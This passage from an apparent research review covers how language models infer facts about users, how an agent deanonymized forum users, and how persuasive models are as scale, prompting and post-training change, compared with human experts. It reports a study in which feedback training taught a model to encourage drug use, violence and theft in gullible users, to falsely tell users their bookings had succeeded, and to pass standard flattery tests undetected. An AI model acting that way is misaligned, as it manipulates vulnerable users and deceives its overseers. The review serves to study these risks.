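User modeling often relies on indirect clues, such as a mentioned landmark that reveals someone's city (*Beyond PII*, 2025). In *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026), models inferred people's broad occupation from their tweets. Gemini was right 78% of the time, DeepSeek 71%, GPT-4o 68% and Llama 36%. A method built on a 2019 language model reached 70%, so newer models had little advantage on this task. The three best models did much better than the older method at inferring interests, scoring 69% to 76% compared with 47%.

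Some personality traits are hard to detect in text. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' guesses with people's own questionnaire answers. For "tends to find fault with others", the correlation was 0.17 for a Llama model and −0.06 for DeepSeek. People rarely criticise others in an interview unless a question invites it, so even a very good reader would have had little evidence of this trait.

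Models are much better at identifying a text's author when the author has left many clues. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that could search the web on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They gave the agent summaries of each user's posts, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave no answer in the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

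The researchers think the models' advantage over human investigators comes from lower cost. A skilled person would recognise the same clues the models used, but might need hours for each case. The users were also easier to identify than most, since they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles and weren't trying to hide their identities.

More reasoning sometimes helped, unlike on SimBench. In a second experiment, models had to find the Hacker News account belonging to each of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 candidates. When 99% of the matches it named had to be correct, GPT-5.2 found 36% of the accounts with low reasoning effort and 45% with high effort. When only 90% had to be correct, effort made no difference. An older method that compared lists of attributes such as employers and programming languages found almost none of the accounts.

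Reasoning probably helps here because a model can use it to check a match. If the forum user worked in Oslo in 2019 and the person on LinkedIn was in Chicago that year, the match is probably wrong. Finding and comparing such facts is more like agentic search than understanding someone's mind. This part of user modeling may therefore keep pace with general competence, even if predicting people's answers doesn't.

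### Training on users' approval

A model can also learn to tell users apart because doing so earns better ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

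In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. In another setting, a booking tool failed, and the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning that harmful advice could win their approval. Short background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and give the rest appropriate advice. It also did so when no user was described as gullible.

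An invented example shows why training favours this. Suppose good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of gameable ones, while encouragement gets one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are gameable, the three possible policies earn the following approval:

- Good advice for everyone: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 30% = 69.2%.
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%.
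- Encouragement for gameable users only: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%.

Telling users apart adds only 1.2 points, but a model that treats everyone alike can't gain those points. If different people approve of different things, rewarding approval is therefore enough to reward user modeling indirectly.

Even a small model learned to treat vulnerable users differently, which supports the argument that post-training can give a model social skill beyond its general competence. But the inference was easy because the clues were in a short description. The original model could probably have identified which users seemed gullible, so training may mainly have taught it to act on that information. The simulated users were also simpler than real people, whose ratings are noisier and whose weaknesses are harder to spot.

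When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on the usual tests of flattery and toxic language, so those tests missed the problem. Mixing in safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started steering users away from booking. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, so the result isn't limited to one small model.

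A later paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), examines the reverse risk, in which users who can only rate answers change what a model tells everyone else. It also notes that developers repeatedly retrain models on new batches of user feedback, much as Williams and colleagues did in simulation.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) casts doubt on the idea that some users are gameable and others aren't. In its experiments, people's compliance depended on how a message used authority, urgency and emotion, and some effects lasted at least a week. If vulnerability changes with the situation, a model trained on real feedback would have to recognise when a person is vulnerable, which is harder than reading a fixed trait from a description. But far more users would be vulnerable at some point, so learning to recognise it would also earn the model more positive feedback.

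## How persuasion changes with model scale

Persuasion has to be tested on people, so researchers study how it changes with scale by running the same experiment with models of different sizes.

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as that the government should build more nuclear power stations, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group, which has a neutral conversation or none. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

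effect = mean final agreement after persuasion − mean final agreement in the control group.

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 45, and the group that hears an argument ends at 57 while the control group ends at 47. The control group moved 2 points without hearing an argument, so the effect is 12 minus 2, or 10 percentage points. That average could mean that everyone moved about 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 points and the rest didn't move. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so researchers could skip the first rating, but collecting it helps them separate the effect from the large differences in people's initial views.

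### Single messages and the forecast of a ceiling

The first large study of scale, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), used short written messages instead of conversations. The researchers had 24 models write 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words on 10 American policy issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters. The largest were Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, whose sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They gave all the open base models the same instruction tuning. Each of 25,982 American adults then read either one message, written by a model or a human researcher, or no message, and gave an opinion.

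A message from a model of average size, 37.9 billion parameters, shifted opinion by 5.8 points. Each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count added 1.26 points, so a tenfold increase added about 2.9 points. On this pattern, growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much persuasiveness as growing from 100 billion to 1 trillion, which takes a hundred times as many extra parameters. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

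The 2024 version forecast an "imminent ceiling" for single messages, at roughly 12 points. One reason was task completion, which means that a message is coherent, stays on topic and argues for the assigned side. Small models often failed at this, and once the researchers adjusted for it, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. The largest models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on it. If this explanation is right, much of the early growth in persuasion looks like growth in general competence, since a model that can't stay on topic will do badly at most tasks.

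The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), put the forecast more cautiously. It fitted a curve that levels off, which predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion only 1.25 points more. The original logarithmic line predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The two performed almost equally well when the researchers left out one model at a time and predicted its result, with average errors of 1.40 for the curve and 1.47 for the line. The forecast of a ceiling therefore depends heavily on the choice of curve. The researchers also noted that training models to persuade, which they had not done, could raise the ceiling.

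### Conversations with larger and smaller models

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by some of the same researchers, repeated the test with conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom took part in three experiments with 19 models and 707 political statements. Training the largest model, xAI's Grok 3, is estimated to have taken about 64,000 times as much computation as training the smallest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

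Conversations persuaded people more than single messages did. GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 with a conversation. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

Across all the models without special training in persuasion, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gain of 1.59 points in persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). But this comparison mixes scale with post-training, because commercial developers train their models further using unpublished methods. Post-training can make a large difference. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had an effect of 8.6 points and the March 2025 version had 11.8, although the two are thought to be the same size. Grok 3, from xAI, fell between the two at 9.1 points, with about twelve times GPT-4o's estimated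 computation.

To isolate scale, the researchers took open base models and gave them all the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25), close to the figure the *International AI Safety Report* cites. Among models with their developers' own post-training, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both no gain from scale and the full gain seen in the controlled models.

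The controlled evidence behind the cleaner estimate does not include the largest models of early 2025. The largest model given the standard post-training was a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Its training took about as much computation as is estimated for GPT-4o, and about a twelfth of the estimate for Grok 3.

These gains look smaller than the 2.9 points for single messages, but the earlier study counted parameters and this one counted computation, which is roughly

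computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with ten times the parameters on the same amount of text takes ten times the computation. If developers also increase the text tenfold, it takes a hundred times as much, and a gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters becomes about 1.45 points per tenfold increase in computation. The two studies may therefore agree on the rate of growth, but they differ on its shape. For conversations, a flexible curve predicted the results no better than a straight line, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off within the range tested.

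### Larger gains from training and prompting

Several cheaper changes raised persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in scale did. The most effective training method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama models, which started at 7.3 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be due to chance.

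The researchers also varied the instructions. Telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best, beating a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible by 2.29 points. Prompts based on psychological techniques were less effective, and two of them, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views first), did worse than the simple instruction.

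The table shows how much more computation would produce each gain if each tenfold increase in computation adds 1.59 points. For example, a gain of 2.32 points corresponds to 10^(2.32/1.59), or about 29, times the computation.

| Change | Gain in points | Equivalent increase in computation |
|---|---|---|
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | 160 times |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | 29 times |
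| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 28 times |
| Reward model, leading commercial models | 0.63 | 2.5 times |
| Personalisation | 0.43 | 1.9 times |

The conversions are rough, because the slope is uncertain and the gains come from different starting points. They also don't show that training for persuasion caused the largest gain, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed in GPT-4o, and the new version may have been better at many things. The reward model is clearer evidence, because its only purpose was to select persuasive replies. With it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the older GPT-4o, whose training took an estimated 50 times as much computation. A small model can therefore have a large surplus in persuasion, as expected from the argument about post-training.

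Some of these gains came with lower accuracy. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, which helped run the study, suggests that a model making more and more claims may run out of reliable facts. False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since the largest Llama model made more of them when the researchers told it to invent information but was no more persuasive.

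### Projecting the trend

The researchers estimated the persuasive effect of leading models at 10.6 points and extrapolated from there using the trend across all models, which rises 1.59 points with each tenfold increase in computation. The projected effect is 12.2 points with ten times the computation and 13.8 points with a hundred times. At the recent rate of growth, those increases in computation would take about seventeen months and nearly three years, respectively. These projections vary considerably with the choice of slope.

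| Slope taken from | Points per tenfold step | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Identical post-training | 1.83 | 12.4 | 14.3 |
| Developers' own post-training | 0.32 | 10.9 | 11.2 |

If the trend across all models continues, a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points, less than the 3.5-point difference between the two versions of GPT-4o. The difference between those versions is also the main reason to distrust the projection, because the next leading models will vary in post-training as well as scale. The trend already fails for some individual models. It predicts that Grok 3 would be 1.7 points more persuasive than the newer GPT-4o, but Grok 3 was 2.7 points less persuasive. Combining the best model, prompt and training from the experiments gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, more than the effect projected for a hundredfold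 increase in computation.

The projection could also be too high. Growth in computation may slow, and some theories of communication hold that persuasion has hard limits. The projection also applies to paid participants who agreed to discuss politics, and a voter who closes the chat after one message will be persuaded less, whatever the model's size.

Newer experiments are only a loose check on the projection. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contests with expert human persuaders, which included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, AI had an effect of about 13 to 14 points, close to the projection for 10 to 100 times the computation. But all the models used the facts-and-evidence prompt, and the topics were 10 statements that champion debaters had chosen as easy to argue for, so the rise from 10.6 points can't be attributed entirely to better models.

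No later study appears to have replaced the 2025 estimate of returns to scale. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) still relies on it when reviewing the effect of size. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined 7 studies containing 12 comparisons between models and people. The results varied widely, and no single factor, including the choice of model, explained the variation to a statistically significant degree. With so few comparisons, the analysis could easily have missed a real effect.

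### Comparing frontier models

Another way to test whether persuasion follows general competence is to compare leading models from several companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two such experiments in the United States. The first, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants. Some talked to a chatbot that argued either for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. Others watched a 30-to-60-second campaign advertisement or received a placebo, such as an unrelated video.

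Chen and colleagues mainly measured the share of people who took the persuader's side afterwards. An effect of 20 points means that 20 more people in every 100 took that side than in the placebo group, so these figures are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

| | Immigrants' college fees | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
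| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| Average of the chatbots | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

Claude came first on both issues and Gemini second. Grok came last on college fees, just behind GPT-4.1, but beat GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage. When the researchers measured agreement on the full five-point scale, Grok came last on both issues. The standard errors are between 1.1 and 1.4 points, so most gaps between adjacent models in the table could be due to chance.

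All four chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. A technical fault replaced the minimum wage video advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues estimated its effect from their earlier experiment. They adjusted that experiment's result from 9.7 points to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. Even the unadjusted figure is lower than every chatbot's.

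However, the median conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot, far more exposure than a short video gives. The comparison also measures persuasion only once someone is talking to the chatbot, leaving out the cost of getting them to start. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey updated to cover research up to late 2025, describes that cost as a major limit on using chatbots in campaigns.

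The second experiment, in November 2025, tested newer models from three of the companies on 6,157 participants. This time each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Half of the chatbots got a simple instruction to persuade, and the other half got the facts-and-evidence prompt from the British experiments.

| | Simple prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
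| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

On average, Claude ranked first and Grok last. Chen and colleagues describe this ranking as stable, but it did not hold within each prompt. GPT-5 had the largest effect with the simple prompt and the smallest with the facts-and-evidence prompt. The margins of error are wide because the results varied between issues and between the two sides of each issue, but GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the facts-and-evidence prompt, so the drop is probably real. A test that uses one prompt for every model may measure how well the prompt suits each model as much as how persuasive the model can be.

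### Whether the ranking follows general competence

Grok 4 shows the clearest mismatch between general competence and persuasion. It scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, which was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3. Yet in August 2025 it was at or near the bottom for persuasion on both issues, when its general competence would have predicted a place near the top, ahead of a lighter model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four models are too few to estimate a correlation, and one exam is an incomplete measure of general competence, but the result fits the British finding that developers' post-training can outweigh size.

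Comparisons between successive models from the same company, however, suggest that the newer models were more persuasive as well as more capable. Grok 4 was in both experiments, so the other companies' models can be measured against it. On the minimum wage, Claude's lead over Grok grew from 3.2 points in the first experiment to 6.0 in the second, and Gemini's grew from 1.4 to 2.9. GPT went from 1.0 point behind to 3.8 ahead. The leads also grew on college fees. Part of the change may come from the design, because the second experiment used different participants and included arguments for both sides.

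Chen and colleagues go further and conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They note that the best score on a test of research-level mathematics rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025, and that in their earlier study, which used Claude 3.5, chatbots did no better than campaign advertisements. The timing is consistent with their conclusion, but developers also changed their post-training over the same period, and Grok 4 shows that a model can gain general ability without becoming unusually persuasive.

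### Whether tailoring helps

Giving models information about the listener made them only slightly more persuasive in the British experiments, though it should help a good deal if persuasion depends on understanding that person. The researchers tested three methods. The first put the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it in the prompt. The second trained models on conversations accompanied by this kind of information and by facts such as age, education and party. The third had the reward model use the same information to choose replies. The average gain was 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) on top of an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

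Earlier experiments had also found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual users using data about them did no better overall than generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found similar results in two studies of controversial American issues.

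The best-known result on the other side comes from debates between people and GPT-4. As Noels and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent when it had no personal information and significantly more persuasive when it did. Both comparisons are with human debaters, so they don't directly measure what tailoring adds. That requires comparing GPT-4 with the information to GPT-4 without it, and the difference can be small even when only one of the two is clearly more persuasive than people.

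Other positive results are based on people's opinions of the messages. In one experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, people judged political advertisements matched to their personality to be more persuasive than generic ones. But people can find a message persuasive without changing what they think or do. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites studies in which chatbots with different personalities and emotional styles asked for charitable donations. These differences affected how much people trusted the chatbot and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they gave.

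Tailoring can also backfire. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in one of two experiments, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a correct guess about the listener adds 1 point and a wrong guess subtracts 2, the model has to guess right more than two thirds of the time for tailoring to help on average. Models are often less accurate than that when they infer personal traits from text, which may be one reason the average gain is so small.

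On this evidence, giving a model a profile of the listener adds little to its persuasiveness, and better user modeling alone would not make models much more persuasive. But the British comparison doesn't measure all the tailoring in a conversation. Even without a profile, a model can answer the objections a listener raises, which may be part of why conversations persuade more than single messages. The profiles also contained only a few demographic facts and a short explanation of one opinion, so fuller information might help more.

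## Contests between AI and human persuaders

Comparing models can show how fast AI is becoming more persuasive, but finding out whether it has overtaken people requires a contest against them. Early contests used single written messages. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an experiment with 4,955 participants, GPT-4's messages on divisive American issues were about as persuasive as those of human persuasion experts, and more persuasive on some issues. The experiment did not test AI in live conversation against skilled people with time to prepare and money at stake.

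Hackenburg and colleagues ran such contests in four preregistered studies, meaning they published their plans before collecting data. They released the results in June 2026 and updated them in November.

### Four groups of human persuaders

In the four studies, 6,923 people recruited online had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after the conversation. A website matched them at random with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes.

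The first group of human persuaders was 132 ordinary workers from an online recruitment platform. The second was 87 people drawn from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers, who had competed in a three-week tournament where the most persuasive advanced each round. The third was 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, and all had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The fourth was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

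The best four persuaders in each of the last three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, so a debater who matched AI would have earned £15. The debaters averaged about £8.50. They also voted on which policies everyone would argue for.

The table shows how far each group shifted opinion relative to the control group, and how much further AI shifted it.

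| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them. AI's own effect was about 13 points in every comparison. The canvassers, who had the most experience and the highest pay, did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because years of fundraising don't help much with typing arguments about the pension age.

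AI also led on all 10 policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among people who opposed the policy at first, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. AI's lead was larger among people who disagreed more at first, though this may be partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

Group averages could hide a few people who are as persuasive as AI, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two studies. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below AI. But most persuaders had only about 8 to 25 conversations, and the method pulls unusual results towards the group's average, so it could understate an exceptional person's effect. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance alone could easily produce more than three. The contest therefore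 shows that people as persuasive as AI are rare among skilled persuaders, but doesn't rule them out.

### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters a chance to do the same. In two four-hour sessions, they used a tool that let them talk to the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

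The debaters then argued about the same policies again for the same rewards. They wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. The coached debaters had the largest effect of any human group, 9.7 points, but it was still 4.1 points smaller than AI's.

This result makes it less likely that AI won through a technique people hadn't thought of, because the debaters had seen its instructions and replies and had started to copy it. But eight hours is a short time to change habits formed over almost nine years of competition, and longer training might have helped more.

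### Winning by saying more

In the first study, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. AI averaged 294 words and began replying in less than a second. To test whether length and speed explained AI's advantage, the researchers made a restricted version that wrote messages of about 51 words and waited about 92 seconds before sending them.

Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers changed the requested length each day to keep the overall average on target. They used the formula

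new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p),

where E is the debaters' average length, M the model's average so far and p the share of the conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 by the halfway point, the new target is (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words.

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction didn't shorten conversations, which still averaged more than six turns, so people leaving sooner can't explain its lower persuasiveness.

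Participants' ratings suggest that the restricted AI lacked information. Ratings for argument strength and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7, and people found the restricted version more human.

Hackenburg and colleagues also used software to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, it no longer mattered much whether the persuader was human.

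The 89% figure is less impressive than it looks because it comes from group averages, which leave out differences between individual conversations. The restriction also changed length, speed and claims together, so it can't show whether the claims themselves persuade people or whether, for example, a long, instant reply makes the writer seem more knowledgeable.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of claims doesn't fully explain the differences in persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. At that rate, the coached debaters' 54% increase in claims should have added about 1.6 points, consistent with the 1.0 they gained. But that increase was only 1.6 claims per conversation, from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and should have beaten them by over 3 points, yet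 it only tied. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, perhaps by choosing claims that suited the listener or by persuading in ways the software didn't count.

Even at human speed, AI was as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study, so the extra volume explains its lead over them but not how it reached their level. A model restricted to that speed would probably still beat ordinary people by a wide margin, since random laypeople had an effect of 4.7 points.

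If volume does persuade people, the accuracy of the models' claims matters more. In these contests, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

### Older and newer models

The contests ran from October 16, 2025, to May 13, 2026, and used six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in his newsletter *Import AI 462* that the two Claude models were the strongest persuaders, followed by the models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hackenburg and colleagues also say Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best.

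The ranking gives little sign that newer models were much more persuasive. Claude Opus 4.1, from 2025, ranked above GPT-5.4, from 2026. AI's effect was also about 13 points in both the first study, which began before the newest of these models came out, and the third. General competence rose considerably over the same period. On this evidence, frontier models' persuasiveness grew more slowly than their other skills, though it had already passed that of human experts.

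This comparison is weak because margins of error and differences between studies could easily hide a gain of 1 or 2 points. The shared prompt may also have suited some models better than others, as happened in the American experiments by Chen and colleagues. And if people can absorb only so many claims in 15 minutes, models that already reach that limit may score alike even when one is more skilled.

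### Donations and lasting effects

The fourth study measured donations, because people can change a survey answer without giving anything up. It used 18 canvassers from the same firm, whose team had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a chatbot on an unrelated topic, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers told Claude to explain what donations achieve, since earlier work had found that the dense factual arguments that change opinions are less effective at getting people to act.

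Canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence per person relative to the control group, and Claude raised them by 17.2 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (interval 6.4 to 15.1). Claude persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave larger amounts. According to the paper's abstract, AI was more than three times as effective, but these figures give a ratio of about 2.7. Both ratios are very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be between almost nothing and 12.8 pence.

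Participants also rated their partner on seven techniques that might encourage giving, such as stirring emotion or helping people plan what to do. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, although only one appeared in its instructions. It may have used more techniques than it was told to, but people who like a conversation also tend to rate everything about it favourably.

A £1 donation to a popular charity is too small a sacrifice to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

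In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, typically about 10 months after the conversations with laypeople and debaters and 5 months after those with canvassers. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both AI and human persuaders. Participants in the donation study received another £1, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered the follow-up, and people who accept such an invitation may differ from those who don't. But the results suggest that a single conversation, even a persuasive one, usually has a modest lasting effect. Repeated conversations might preserve or increase the effect, but the contests didn't test this.

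### Limits of the contests

All the conversations were typed, which matters if AI wins by saying more. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, while people speak at roughly 150. In a spoken conversation, AI couldn't talk much faster than a person without becoming hard to follow, so it would lose most of its lead in word count. It might lose its lead in persuasion too, since the restricted AI tied with the coached debaters. People may also gain from tone of voice and physical presence, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text and attentive listening added nothing.

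The website also slowed the human persuaders because they couldn't paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers set these limits to stop people from using AI-written messages. But a campaigner working from home could keep a file of prepared paragraphs and send one in seconds, which might close part of the gap, at least on familiar topics.

The human persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Outside experiments, people often change their minds because of someone they know, such as a sister or a family doctor, and the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to people like these. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people knew they were talking to a machine, although earlier research found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

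Participants were also paid to take part, and few voters would give an unknown chatbot 14 minutes of attention. This limits AI's practical influence more than it weakens the comparison, since the human persuaders had the same paid audience.

Finally, the policy contests tested one style of persuasion. Every model had instructions to use facts and evidence, which may partly explain why the number of claims predicted success so closely. People also persuade by building trust over months, offering favours, or making someone afraid of being left out. The results don't show whether AI is better than experts at any of these.

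### A game in which saying too much loses

If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, it may not need to know much about the listener. Moore and colleagues tested this with their game of three policy proposals, in which a persuader who reveals everything loses.

In the researchers' example, the proposals concern language models, and the persuader wants the target to choose A. The target likes safety, fast development and public trust. It adds 1 to a proposal's score for each of these the proposal increases and subtracts 1 for each the proposal decreases. The target can't see the four effects marked "hidden" unless the persuader reveals them. The remaining effects are invented to complete the example.

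| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | After two facts | After all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (hidden) | +1 (hidden) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (hidden) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the start, the target prefers C. The persuader wins by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie, and the first target, a programmed bot, keeps its earlier choice in a tie. If the persuader also reveals the good news about B, the target chooses B.

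Which facts persuade depends on the target. Praising A's speed would make A less attractive to a target who disliked fast development. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in the revealed condition, but has to ask in the hidden condition. The bot then answers truthfully but never volunteers information.

A persuader who names facts at random will occasionally win. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the result and five make no difference. After n random choices, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is

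P = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the probability of avoiding both harmful facts, and the part in brackets is the probability of then naming both useful ones. The chance is highest, at 7.5%, with six facts.

The table gives success rates for OpenAI's o3 and for human persuaders, with the number of games in brackets. In the second experiment, people replaced the bot and acted out assigned values. In the third, they chose according to their own values, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

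| Target | Condition | o3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% (about 200) | 29% (202) |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% (about 200) | 22% (199) |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% (43) | 34% (44) |
| People with assigned values | Revealed | 66% (35) | 35% (62) |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% (23) | 37% (57) |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% (18) | 54% (48) |

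When the bot's mind was hidden, o3 did no better than chance, winning about as often as a persuader who revealed five or six facts at random. On average, o3 revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while human persuaders revealed only 2.5 facts and asked 6.1 questions.

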